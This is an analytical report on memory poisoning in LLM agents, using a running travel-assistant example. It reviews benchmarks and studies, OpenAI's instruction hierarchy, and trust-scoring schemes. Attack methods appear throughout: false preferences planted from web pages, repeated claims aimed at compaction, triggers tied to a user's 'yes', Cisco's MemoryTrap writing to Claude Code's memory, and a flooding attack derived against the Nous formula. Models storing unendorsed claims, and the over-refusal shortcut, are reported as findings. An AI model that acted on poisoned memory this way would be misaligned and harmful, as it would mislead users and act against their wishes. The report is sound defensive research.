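| Entry | Subject | Author |
|---|---|---|
| "Priya prefers aisle seats." | Priya | Priya |
| "Priya prefers this hotel chain." | Priya | A travel website |
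| "Priya has gold status with the airline." | Priya | The airline's booking system |
| "The airline charges €60 for a cabin bag." | The airline | A travel website |

Many stores record only whom an entry is about or which account owns it. The user identifier that Mem0 attaches would be the same for the first three rows. A rule that admits only facts about the current user, such as the one in NeuSymMS, would exclude a stranger's CV but admit the false hotel preference.

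Some entries written by outsiders are worth keeping. The airline knows Priya's status better than she may remember it. But a travel website has no way of knowing which hotels she likes, so software can reject it as a source for her preferences without establishing whether the statement is true. The software could discard the entry or save it as "a travel website claimed that Priya prefers this chain", which is accurate and much less useful to the attacker.

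Assistants lose track of who made a claim even when nobody is attacking them. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, each with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, on 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim. In one, the user stated it. In the other, it came only from a source such as a third-party report, a tool or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never endorsed it. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, the model stored some unendorsed claims in a form that implied more authority than their source allowed. In the remaining combination, it stored none of the unendorsed claims.

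On average this happened in 17.8% of cases. The models saved only 26.0% of the unendorsed claims in any form, so about two-thirds of the saved claims had lost the distinction. Zhan and colleagues adapted most of the instructions from products such as Mem0 and Letta to fit a common test, so the rates do not measure the products themselves.

Recording the original author is technically simple if the software does it when it saves the entry. *REMORA* (2026), a design for a voice assistant that helps people recall past conversations, stores the speaker, the exact words and a link to the transcript beside each summary. The model reads the summary, and a user who asks what the summary is based on gets the exact words. The signed entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* is also a user preference, for a software testing tool. The memory service signed the entry, so only its links to earlier steps could show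 whether the preference came from a web page.

A label in the prompt can also make the assistant less likely to save the false entry, but the effect varies greatly between models. Pulipaka and colleagues tagged outside documents and told the assistant not to form memories from tagged text. For preferences and beliefs, this cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false entries from 99.8% to 4.6%, while GPT-5.4's rate fell only to 69.6% and DeepSeek's to 78.8%. Instructions refined by an automated search lowered Kimi's rate to 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% when the researchers let the attack adapt to them.

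### How general the problem is

MPBench, the benchmark Dash and colleagues used to test Hermes and OpenClaw, covers more than false facts about users. Its attacks use all four write channels, including direct commands to remember something and the conversion of completed tasks into procedures. Dash and colleagues trace the attacks to nine weaknesses, three of which directly concern source labels.

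A model cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from once several sources share its context. This affects compaction and standing instructions to save useful information, where the model chooses what to save. Compaction prompts usually don't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted text. Text from any source in the shared context window can also influence what the agent writes to memory.

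In the attack on compaction, the attacker repeats a claim, verbatim or paraphrased, across the material the agent reads, and the model treats the repetition as a sign of importance. Hermes stored the hostile content in 85.17% of these cases and OpenClaw in 45.10%. If each passage had kept a label naming its author, software could have counted ten repetitions on one website as a single source.

MPBench's attack success rate averages 50.46% across both agents. Like the 99.8% for GPT-5.5, this figure counts only whether the hostile entry was written to memory. The retrieval success rate (RSR) averages 41.05%. It is the share of successfully written entries that were later reflected in the agent's response, and retrieval alone does not count. It therefore does not mean that 41% of all attempts changed the agent's behaviour. Both averages combine very different results for Hermes and OpenClaw.

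Prompt injection filters scan incoming text for signs of a command, which many of these attacks lack. PIGuard and DataFilter both did worse than PromptArmor. PIGuard caught 38.33% of the attacks, and retraining it on memory poisoning raised that only to 47.67%. DataFilter caught 23.00% and raised false alarms on more than half of the harmless inputs. A filter that reads the Lisbon article has no information about which hotels Priya likes. It could still work out that the article is not a source for her preferences by comparing who wrote the text with who the proposed entry is about, but a scan for commands does not make that comparison.

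MPBench used a single model, but *MemForm* (2026), a later benchmark, found broad susceptibility across six models and only partial protection from the defences it tested. In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned text that arrived through a tool or another agent generally corrupted behaviour at least as often as poisoned text from user input. If the agents had given less weight to outside text, it should have corrupted their behaviour less often than user input did.

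### Web agents that store whole pages

Some agents store a raw record of each task, including the pages they saw, instead of choosing which facts to save. They then use the record as an example in later tasks. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Pennsylvania State University and Amazon Web Services, tests what happens when one of those pages contains hostile instructions.

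The experiments used about 280 pairs of tasks on test copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site. In each pair, the first task left a record from one site, and the second took place on another. An attack succeeded if the agent opened an address that would trigger an action the user had not requested, such as adding a product to the basket or posting a five-star review.

When websites worked normally, the attack's highest success rate was 22.3% on GPT-5.2 and 4.6% on GPT-5 mini. The researchers then made the sites unreliable by dropping 40% of clicks, reversing the scroll direction and scrambling typed text. With hostile instructions written for an agent in difficulty, the success rate rose from 3.6% to 32.5% on GPT-5 mini and from 6.4% to 23.4% on GPT-5.2. The agents also took more than twice as many steps on the unreliable sites. This gave the attack more chances and may explain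 part of the rise, though the rate on GPT-5 mini grew ninefold.

These figures cover only the last of the three stages. Zou and colleagues put the hostile text directly into the stored record and paired tasks with similar content to make retrieval likely. The agents also performed poorly without an attack, when GPT-5.2 completed 17.0% of tasks.

Hostile text can still be traced to its source in a raw record, unlike in a summary, because it sits inside a page from a known site. The agents followed the text anyway. Ordinary software could use the source to enforce a rule, such as blocking text from a shop from causing a post on a forum. Limiting an agent to the current task's website does not enforce that rule, because the agent has permission to use the forum by the time the old text takes effect.

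### What user confirmation can and cannot repair

Asking Priya before saving an entry about her seems the obvious remedy. She knows whether she prefers that hotel chain, and she could reject the entry if a notice showed her the proposed text and the page behind it. If she accepts it, the software can record her as its endorser, separately from the original author. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test user review as a defence, so their study doesn't show how many false entries people would catch.

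Today's assistants usually save memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the MPBench team) analysed 2,050 memory entries donated by ChatGPT users. Only 84, or 4%, followed a message in which the researchers detected an explicit request to remember or forget something. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed less direct requests.

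In the conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it did so about once every eleven messages. Users would soon start dismissing a confirmation notice out of habit if it appeared for every save, particularly as 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. Asking only when someone other than the user supplied the content would be more sensible, but the assistant can do that only if it has kept track of who supplied it. Pulipaka and colleagues checked two of the prompt defences they tried for side effects and found that the assistants still saved what users directly asked them to save, but such requests preceded only a small share of the entries in the ChatGPT sample.

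Confirmation also works poorly for statements the user cannot judge. Priya may not know whether a web address in a document is her company's login page, and if she approves a false one, it will look better supported. She also cannot approve an exception to the company's spending rule.

An agent may also treat the user's "yes" to something else as consent to save an entry. In one MPBench attack, the hostile text tells the agent to save an entry when the user next gives an ordinary affirmative reply. The attack wrote the entry in 67.89% of cases on OpenClaw, the highest rate of any attack on that agent, and in 76.00% on Hermes. Consent to a memory write should therefore go through a separate control that displays the entry, and the model should not infer it from the conversation.

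#### MemoryTrap

Researchers at Cisco found a related weakness, which they named MemoryTrap, in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In their demonstration, a user asked the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install the project's required packages, and the user agreed. Code in the installation then changed the agent's memory files and settings, and the changes persisted across projects and restarts. When asked where to keep a secret access key, the altered agent recommended an insecure place and gave no warning.

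The user had approved an installation but never saw a proposed memory entry. The version Cisco tested loaded the start of each memory file into the system prompt, where the model treated it as trusted guidance from the user. The file's location in effect served as its source label, even though a stranger's package had written the text.

Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of the Cisco researchers calls this the right fix for the path they found and asks how many other agents still trust stored context by default. The change gave the memory files less authority but did not establish who wrote them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user, including scripts that run as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is a common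 boundary in computer security, but it means that a memory file labelled "user-written" could have been written by any program the user has run. Idan Habler of Cisco, interviewed for Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, recommends tracking the origin of memories, giving them expiry dates and requiring explicit authorisation.

### Attempts in the wild

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far. Microsoft (2026) found evidence of real use when its security team reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. The team found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies were ordinary businesses in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products.

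Most of these attempts used a web page button labelled as a way to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, which their makers promote as a way to become more visible in AI answers.

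Microsoft's findings are good evidence that companies try to influence assistants' memories for marketing, but Microsoft counted attempts and gives no figure for how many assistants stored the text or later recommended the company behind it. It reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. The findings include no case of a criminal using the method to steal money or data.

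Unlike the Lisbon article, the marketing prompts arrive in the user's own input field. Software that labels text by channel would therefore mark them as user-written, and a defence that tags outside documents would leave them untagged, even though a company wrote the words and the user only clicked a button. An assistant could record that a link had filled in the prompt and ask before saving anything from it. Without that record, even a model that strictly ranked users above web pages would give the company's request the same authority as the user's own.

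## Telling the model which text to obey: OpenAI's ranking of system, user and tool text

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. When instructions from a company, a user or a web page conflict, the model should follow the one at the highest level. The table applies the levels to the travel agent, from highest to lowest.

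| Level | Where the text comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Treat instructions in web pages as information by default |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | A rule that OpenAI adds for younger users |
| Developer | The company that builds the application | "Fares above €800 need a manager's approval." |
| User | The person using the application | "Find me a flight to Lisbon." |
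| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can override | The usual tone of voice |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, files, images and the model's own earlier messages | A web page that recommends a hotel |

In this scheme, a system message comes from OpenAI. The company that deploys the travel agent is a developer, so its system prompt is developer-level text. OpenAI adopted this order in September 2025, when it placed Root above System. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list three later updates to the Spec, the last in August 2026, and mention no change to the order.

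The model should treat text with no authority as information and ignore any instructions in it, unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates authority to it. If Priya asks the agent to follow the steps on an embassy's visa page, her request gives those steps authority. Delegation can also be implicit, since someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI wants the model to consider how much the user knows about the text and controls it. An instruction file in the current project therefore counts for more than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page should get no trust. These distinctions within the broad "tool" label are useful, but they rely on the model's judgement.

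OpenAI ranks the model's own messages low. By that standard, a plan the agent saved to memory has no authority of its own, and each step needs support from the user's request or the company's rules.

### Saved memories have no level of their own

The order of authority has no entry for saved memories. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model, not the entire product, and lists memory among the product features that also matter. A memory entry's authority therefore depends largely on how the application presents it. The Spec gives developers a lot of freedom here, since it defines the user role as both input from end users and a catch-all for data that the model should receive.

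The Spec's ranking comes closest to a rule for memory in an example about a shop's customer service agent. In its message, the developer forbids free shipping, then quotes the customer's communication preferences, much as software might insert them from a memory store, and tells the model to use them for style only. The quoted preferences include a thank-you line at the end of each answer and any shipping discount the customer wants. OpenAI accepts only an answer that refuses the free shipping and includes the thank-you line, so leaving out the line is also a violation.

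OpenAI lets a user's history override a guideline, such as the default tone, but in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, personalisation should never override a higher-level principle. A memory that Priya likes blunt answers can make the replies blunter but shouldn't make them less truthful, because truthfulness is a user-level default that only an explicit instruction can change.

### How a source label reaches the model

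An application can show a retrieved entry's source through the role of the message containing it, delimiters around it, or a source field beside it.

The role is a field that the application sets when it sends a message. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how three providers use it. OpenAI and Google give tool results a type of their own, while Anthropic puts them in marked blocks inside user messages, so an Anthropic user message can contain text that no user wrote. The provider's software marks each role with special tokens in the text that the model receives. Typing "administrator" into a chat does not change the role field, which makes a role harder to forge than the names in ElizaOS's log. Forgery is still possible, and He and colleagues cite attacks in which text that imitated the role markers confused models.

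OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted data in a block reserved for it where one is available, and otherwise in a structured format such as JSON or XML. The software must also "escape" the data by replacing any characters that the format uses as delimiters (the quotation marks, tags or other symbols that separate quoted material from the text around it). Without this step, a hostile page could include its own closing tag, and the rest of its text would appear to be outside the quotation.

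A source field is a note such as "source: travel blog, unverified" that the software keeps with the entry and prints beside it. It can hold details that a role cannot, such as which of two users wrote the text. But it helps only if the model has been trained to interpret it or the developer's instructions explain it.

#### Where products put memory

Hermes puts memory in the system prompt, as Claude Code once did, while OpenClaw's search tool presumably returns it as a tool result. Under OpenAI's ranking, a blogger's sentence saved in memory would have the operator's authority on Hermes and no authority on OpenClaw.

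Coding agents can raise the rank of stored text in a similar way. He and colleagues found that agents passed saved goals and scheduled tasks back to the model as user messages, even when the content had come from a tool. In one of their tests, a model refused a request it read in a file but carried out the same request when it arrived as a user message. Software that loads memory should therefore choose each entry's role according to who wrote it, and should not place entries of unknown origin among the operator's instructions.

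### One sentence in three places

Suppose the travel agent retrieves a sentence that first appeared on a travel blog: "Book airport transfers with TagusCar, which is the cheapest company in Lisbon." The company name is invented. Under the rules, the model should treat the sentence differently for each way it is presented.

| Presented as | What the model should do with the instruction | If Priya now asks for another company |
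|---|---|---|
| System message | Follow it unless a Root rule forbids it | Keep to TagusCar and tell her that it cannot book the other company |
| User message | Follow it if the company's rules allow it and the booking is part of the task | Book the company she has just asked for |
| Labelled quotation from a web page | Use the sentence as information only | Book the company she has just asked for |

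In OpenAI's scheme, the travel company's own instructions would go in a developer message, but a stranger's blog post would still override Priya's request, as in the first row.

As a user message, the old sentence is overridden by Priya's new request, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. But if the software adds stored entries after her request, the old sentence becomes the later message, and the rule, read literally, would let it replace what she has just asked for. Loading memory before the request avoids this, and dating each entry would also help.

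If Priya said, "Use whichever transfer company that blog recommends," she would give the quotation authority, and the agent could follow the recommendation within the company's rules. It should still check with her if the page contained something she probably did not expect, such as a request for her passport number.

### Training models to follow the ranking

Developers train models to apply such a ranking. OpenAI's method goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which compares a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems protect themselves by giving programs different privileges. The paper proposes that a model should likewise follow the more privileged of two conflicting instructions.

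According to The Decoder, a technology news site, that early work used GPT-3.5 Turbo and three levels of priority, and relied on other language models to score the answers. Willison, in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested GPT-4o mini soon afterwards and found that the hierarchy had little effect on common prompt injection methods. Rehberger concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

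OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (March 2026) introduced IH-Challenge, a training dataset for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The dataset's tasks set system, developer, user and tool instructions against one another. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), who built the dataset at OpenAI, explain why it is hard to train a model to obey the higher-ranked instruction. The model may break a higher-ranked rule because it is unable to carry the rule out, which has nothing to do with ranking. It may also learn to refuse too often, a shortcut that avoids violations without resolving the conflict properly.

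Using another language model to score answers adds errors. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models as judges and found that they often preferred answers that followed the user and violated the system prompt. On a set of short conversations where the two frequently conflicted, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Training on such judgments could teach a model to rank user text above system text. IH-Challenge avoids this problem by checking answers with simple Python scripts.

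Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini on the dataset and generated new adversarial examples during training. Its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model also became more helpful on general safety evaluations, so it had not just learned to refuse. It reached the ceiling of an internal test of prompt injection against agents, but the attacks in that test do not adapt to the model. These are the developer's own results for one small model.

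The remaining 5.9% matters more for memory than for a single conversation because an agent may load the same hostile entry many times. If a model had an independent 5.9% chance of following the entry in each session, the chance that it would do so at least once in 20 sessions would be

1 − 0.941²⁰ ≈ 0.70

or about 70%. Real sessions are not independent, and the 5.9% is an average over very different tests, so the calculation is only an illustration of how small failure rates add up.

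#### An independent test

McCauley (2026), at the security company HiddenLayer, tested OpenAI's ranking in *IH-Benchmark*. The benchmark covers conflicts between system and user instructions and between user instructions and tool text. It uses simulated agents and sorts the tests into seven categories by what the higher-ranked instruction requires.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), a training study that uses the benchmark, describes the scoring rule:

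score = pass rate under attack / pass rate on control prompts

A model that met a requirement on 80% of the control prompts and 60% of the attacked ones would score 0.75, which is 60% divided by 80%. Dividing by the control rate avoids counting it as a failure to respect the ranking when a model is generally unable to meet a requirement. GPT-5 mini judges the answers in the study, so the doubts about model judges apply here too, although the judge gets separate instructions for each category.

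McCauley found that several models were more reliable at resisting unauthorised tool actions than at resisting injected instructions that changed the language or factual content of an answer. With such a model, the travel agent might refuse to make the €400 transfer but still give Priya a bag fee supplied by an attacker. A model can have this weakness and still get a high overall score. Strengthening the higher-ranked instruction in the prompt helped, but the benefit depended on the model and how the conflicting instruction arrived.

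#### Why a trained model can still disregard a label

A model generates its answer from all the text in the prompt, so lower-ranked text can still affect the answer even when it carries a role or source label. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can internally give too much weight to a user's request and fail to preserve the system instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and models sometimes generalise from it in unintended ways.

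Training a model to rank instructions by source may not transfer to retrieved memory. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* trains on conversations with only a system message and a user message, but its benchmarks also include other boundaries, so success on them depends partly on whether the training transfers. A stored entry inside a user message, with a note that a website wrote it, is even further from those training examples. On CrAIBench, which tested models that are now old, most memory injections still succeeded under two of the three system prompts despite a notice that retrieved text was data.

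### For and against trusting what users wrote

Priya is entitled to decide how she travels. If the agent treated everything she told it last month as suspect, she would have to repeat it, and the memory would be of little use. OpenAI's ranking is consistent with this, since users can change many of the model's defaults, and in the shop example ignoring the customer's request about style is an error. Most entries in the sample of ChatGPT memories also reflected what the user had said.

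The main objection is that the label "user-written" may cover text from a colleague, a stranger on Discord or a company whose button filled in the prompt. OpenAI wants the model to work out where pasted text begins, treat it as if the user had quoted it, and ask before taking an action with serious consequences when the source of an instruction is unclear. The model has some chance of doing this when it can see the whole message, but if the assistant has saved only one line, it loses the clues to where that line came from.

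Even a genuine entry has limits. The developer outranks the user, so the €800 approval rule still applies, and an old message should not authorise a new payment by itself. Under the Spec, an agent may act only within a scope it shares with the user, which covers things like permitted tools, costs and side effects. Every scope must have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. If Priya wrote "book whatever looks good" for a trip in March, that permission should not cover a trip in September.

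A strict version of this rule would make the agent less useful. Priya may have asked it in advance to rebook her if the airline cancels her flight, and she could lose the last seat if the agent waits for her to wake up and confirm. The agent can reasonably honour such a request if it has clear limits, for example the same destination, a fare below €800 and an expiry date at the end of the trip. Software outside the model can check those limits before the agent pays.

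The shop example suggests a good compromise for ordinary preferences. The company could tell the model to use stored preferences when choosing among permitted options, but not to take payees, approvals or spending limits from them. But the developer then has to foresee what users will want. If Priya had asked the agent to send every itinerary to her partner, it would stop treating that request as an instruction unless the company's instructions covered it or she repeated it.

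### Obeying an instruction and believing a claim

The ranking determines which instruction the model should follow, not which statements are true. In the TagusCar example, moving the sentence from a web quotation to a system message gives the model a reason to book that company, but no new evidence that the company is the cheapest.

The difference matters most for entries that contain no instruction. A model that ignored every command in every web page could still treat the planted note about Priya's hotel chain as true, and then act much as if she had asked for that chain. OpenAI deals with false claims separately from the order of authority. According to OpenAI's release notes, the August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

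In practice, a text's rank may affect whether a model believes it as well as whether the model obeys it. He and colleagues argue that even without special training, models learn from ordinary training conversations to trust system and user text more than tool text. If so, loading the blog's sentence into the system prompt makes the agent more likely to book TagusCar and to assure Priya that nobody in Lisbon is cheaper.

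## Trust scores taken from wording or from source: the Nous experiments

A memory system can do some of the model's work of judging stored claims by giving each entry a numerical trust score. It uses the score to decide what to store, what to retrieve, or which of two conflicting claims to prefer. The system can compute the score from the entry's content, including its wording, or from its source. Attackers choose their own words, so they partly control a score based on wording.

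In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested content-based trust scores on an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. The agent writes a database query for each question and saves both in a store shared by all staff. It then uses similar past cases as worked examples when it answers new questions.

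The attack, called MINJA, comes from earlier research and needs only an ordinary user's access. The attacker asks routine-looking questions that include a false notice about where one patient's data is kept. If the agent saves the notice and later retrieves it, a doctor who asks about that patient may get another patient's records.

### Legitimate entries that crowd out the attack

The researchers first measured how much the attack depends on an empty memory. They ran it on an empty store and on one with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

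| Store before the attack | Entries retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

In the last two rows, the attack used four messages instead of two, but the extra messages made little difference when the agent still retrieved three entries.

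The retrieval method explains much of the drop on GPT-4o mini. This agent ranks entries by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The doctor's question contains one patient number, and legitimate entries about that patient contain the same number. The false entries also contain a second number, which makes them less similar to the question. The legitimate entries took most of the three places, and the false ones came back when the agent retrieved more entries. On Llama, the false entries got through nearly every time, but the model seems to have followed the correct examples beside them.

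Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital with millions of records. That holds only for patients who already have legitimate entries in the agent's memory, because entries about other people are less likely to be retrieved instead of the false one. A new patient might have no entries. An attacker who could guess the doctor's question might also word the false entry to match it more closely.

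The experiment used one pair of patients and one question, with 50 variants of the attack text. Some of the published rates do not fit 50 attempts. For example, the 7% is rounded from 6.67%, which would be three and a third successes out of 50. The large drop is probably real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### One filter that stored nothing and one that stored 54 attacks

The defence scores each candidate entry from 0 to 1 before the agent saves it. A guard model assesses whether the generated code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer is correct. Further checks can lower the score, including a search for known attack patterns and a second run of the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. The agent saves only entries with a high enough score.

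The system applies the scores again at retrieval. It reduces an entry's trust as the entry ages, drops entries whose trust is below a threshold, and ranks the rest by a combination of trust and similarity to the question.

This defence is stronger in the experiment than it would be in a hospital. The guard compares answers with the dataset's correct answers, which a hospital would not have for new questions, and the pattern search looks for the kind of wording that the test attacks use. None of the signals depends on who sent the request.

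The researchers ran 101 attack queries against the defended agent, once with GPT-4o mini and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each run, the same model served as both agent and guard.

With GPT-4o mini, the memory filter rejected all 23 candidate entries that reached it. Their scores averaged 0.28, and none exceeded 0.4. Nothing was stored, so no attack got into memory, but the agent also had no long-term memory to use. Only two of the 101 attack queries appear among the filter's rejections. The researchers think the guard stopped many of the others earlier.

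With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter considered 151 candidates. It rejected 69, which scored 0.28 to 0.40, and accepted 82, which all received the maximum trust score of 1.0. Of the accepted entries, 54 were attacks and 28 were legitimate, so about two-thirds of the resulting memory was poisoned.

Careful calibration of the threshold, which the study's abstract recommends, could not have helped in the Gemini run. The 54 attacks and the 28 legitimate entries had the same score, so any threshold would have admitted all of them or none. The retrieval filter could not have separated them either, because a threshold of 0.5 would have removed nothing and ageing lowers the trust of true and false entries alike.

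All 54 missed attacks contained a marker word that the paper lists among the guard's own keywords, although the abstract calls these attacks subtle. The guard's approval seems to have outweighed that clue. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues describe the result as a "confidence filter", which passed well-phrased attacks because the model was confident in them. They suggest checking a claimed change of patient number against a protected database. That would work well here because the result would depend on the hospital's own records, not on how persuasive the entry is.

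### How Nous updates a belief

Nous is a memory system that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes the system and tests whether these probabilities help an agent and whether they can resist poisoning. Singh, at the Indian Institute of Technology Ropar, built Nous and is the preprint's only author.

Suppose the travel agent needs to know whether an airline charges €60 or €20 for a cabin bag. Most memory systems would store each claim as a separate entry. Nous uses a language model to extract the airline, the attribute "bag fee" and the stated value from each session, then adjusts the probabilities of the two fees.

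The adjustment follows Bayes' rule. Let *n* be the number of possible values and *r* the reliability of the new claim, meaning the probability that the source would report the true value. If the claim is that the value is *x*, Nous gives each possible value *v* a likelihood:

*L*(*x* | *v*) = *r* if *v* = *x*

*L*(*x* | *v*) = (1 − *r*) / (*n* − 1) for every other value

It multiplies each value's old probability by this likelihood, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

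*p*new(*v*) = *L*(*x* | *v*) *p*old(*v*) / Σ *L*(*x* | *v*′) *p*old(*v*′)

The sum in the denominator covers all *n* values. If the fee is equally likely to be €60 or €20 and a source with *r* = 0.9 reports €60, the probability of €60 rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

The basic version of Nous gives every claim a reliability of 0.99, so a value with a prior probability of just over 1% becomes the most probable after a single claim. The result is often the same as keeping the newest value, a rule known as last-write-wins.

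Singh found that the Bayesian update had no advantage over last-write-wins on three conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people. Singh attributes this to ordinary conversations rarely containing contradictory claims from unreliable sources. The update started to help when each claim had its own reliability. On a test built from contradictions and outdated facts, Nous scored 100, last-write-wins 67, and a language model reading the raw memories 90. Singh designed this test to isolate the effect, so the perfect score is little evidence of how Nous would perform in everyday use.

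### Reliability from wording, capped by source

For that test, Nous estimated *r* from epistemic markers, words that express certainty or doubt. "The fee is definitely €60" gets a higher reliability than "I think the fee might be €60". This is reasonable for honest speakers, who tend to hedge when unsure, but an attacker has no reason to hedge. When Singh scored poisoned claims this way, confidently worded ones received a mean reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged wording.

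Singh's remedy is to give each source a reliability of its own and use the lower of the two numbers:

*r* = min(provenance, content)

If a web page has a provenance reliability of 0.2 and its confidently worded claim has a content score of 0.96, then *r* = 0.2. Confident wording cannot raise *r* above the source's reliability, but hedged wording can lower it, so a booking agent's guess gets a lower score than the same agent's firm statement.

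An average would not provide this protection. The average of 0.2 and 0.96 is 0.58, and an attacker could raise it further by making the wording more confident. Adding source and content scores also caused trouble in retrieval, where *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found no usable setting for a provenance term added to similarity.

### The flood test

Singh tested the rule by flooding the memory with false claims. Each trial contained four trusted entries and 1 to 50 false ones from an untrusted source with a reliability of 0.2. The experiment compared four strategies, with 400 trials for each combination of strategy and flood size. The attack's success rate stayed at 0% with the source cap but reached 100% with the naive strategies.

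To see why the choice of strategy matters, suppose the airline's booking system has reported the bag fee as €60 four times and an attacker's web pages now list it as €20. Singh does not state the reliability of trusted entries, so this calculation assumes 0.9. It also assumes that both fees are equally likely at the start.

When there are two possible values, a claim multiplies the odds of its own value by *r* / (1 − *r*). Each trusted entry multiplies the odds of €60 by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Four such entries give odds of 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1, a probability of about 99.98%.

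| How the memory settles the fee | False entries needed to make €20 the answer |
|---|---|
| The newest entry wins | 1, if it arrives last |
| The most frequent value wins | 5 |
| Bayesian update, with *r* = 0.96 for the confident false claims | 3 |
| Bayesian update, with *r* capped at 0.2 for the false claims | No number is enough |

The result in the third row is worse than a simple count would give. Each confident falsehood multiplies the odds of €20 by 0.96 / 0.04 = 24, so three multiply them by 24³ = 13,824, which outweighs the four trusted entries. A Bayesian memory that estimates reliability from wording can therefore be easier to poison than one that just counts.

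In the last row, each false entry multiplies the odds of €20 by 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4. One false page therefore raises the odds of €60, the true fee, from 6,561:1 to 26,244:1, and each further page in the flood quadruples them again.

### When an untrusted claim counts against itself

That last result is a little worrying. With two possible values, a reliability of 0.2 means that the source is wrong four times out of five, so the formula treats a claim of €20 as good evidence for €60. But an unknown website is usually just uninformative, and its claims should have little effect in either direction.

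An attacker who knew the rule could exploit it by publishing the correct fee, €60, on untrusted pages. Each page divides the odds of €60 by four, so the odds are 6,561 / 4⁶, or about 1.6 to 1, after six pages and about 0.4 to 1 after seven. The agent then believes that the fee is €20, although every source it has read gave the correct figure. Singh does not report this attack, which, like the other calculations in this passage, is deduced from the published formula.

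The min rule can produce the same effect without an attacker. If a trusted colleague writes that the fee is probably €60, and the hedge lowers the content score to 0.25, the claim divides the odds of €60 by three, even though the colleague was confirming that figure.

A reliability of 0.5 has no effect when there are two possible values, but the neutral point changes with the number of values. In general, a claim multiplies the odds of its own value against any other by

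*r*(*n* − 1) / (1 − *r*)

This factor equals 1 when *r* = 1/*n*. A claim lowers the probability that it is true when *r* is below 1/*n* and raises it when *r* is above. For an untrusted source with *r* = 0.2, the factor is as follows.

| Possible values (*n*) | Neutral reliability (1/*n*) | Factor for one untrusted claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
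| 10 | 0.10 | 2.25 |

A flood of false claims can succeed under the same cap if there are ten possible values instead of two. Four trusted claims with *r* = 0.9 then give odds of 81⁴, about 43 million to 1, in favor of the true value, but each false claim multiplies the odds of the false value by 2.25, so the false value overtakes the true one at the 22nd false claim. If the flood test involved fewer than five values, its 0% result follows from the formula at any flood size, and testing up to 50 false entries adds little evidence.

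The number of values can also grow. When Nous encounters a new value, it adds it to the list with a small probability. An attacker could start with the two fees, add four invented ones to bring *n* to 6, and then repeat the €20 claim. At a factor of 1.25 per claim, 40 repetitions would overturn the four trusted entries.

Nous's method of forgetting could make these attacks easier. Without new evidence, the probabilities drift towards equality, so old beliefs become less certain. Suppose the probability of €60 has fallen to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. A single untrusted page stating the correct fee would lower the odds to 3 to 4, making €20 more probable.

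The code might guard against one or both problems even though the formula does not, but this remains unverified. Singh describes the code as public, but the paper doesn't say where to find it.

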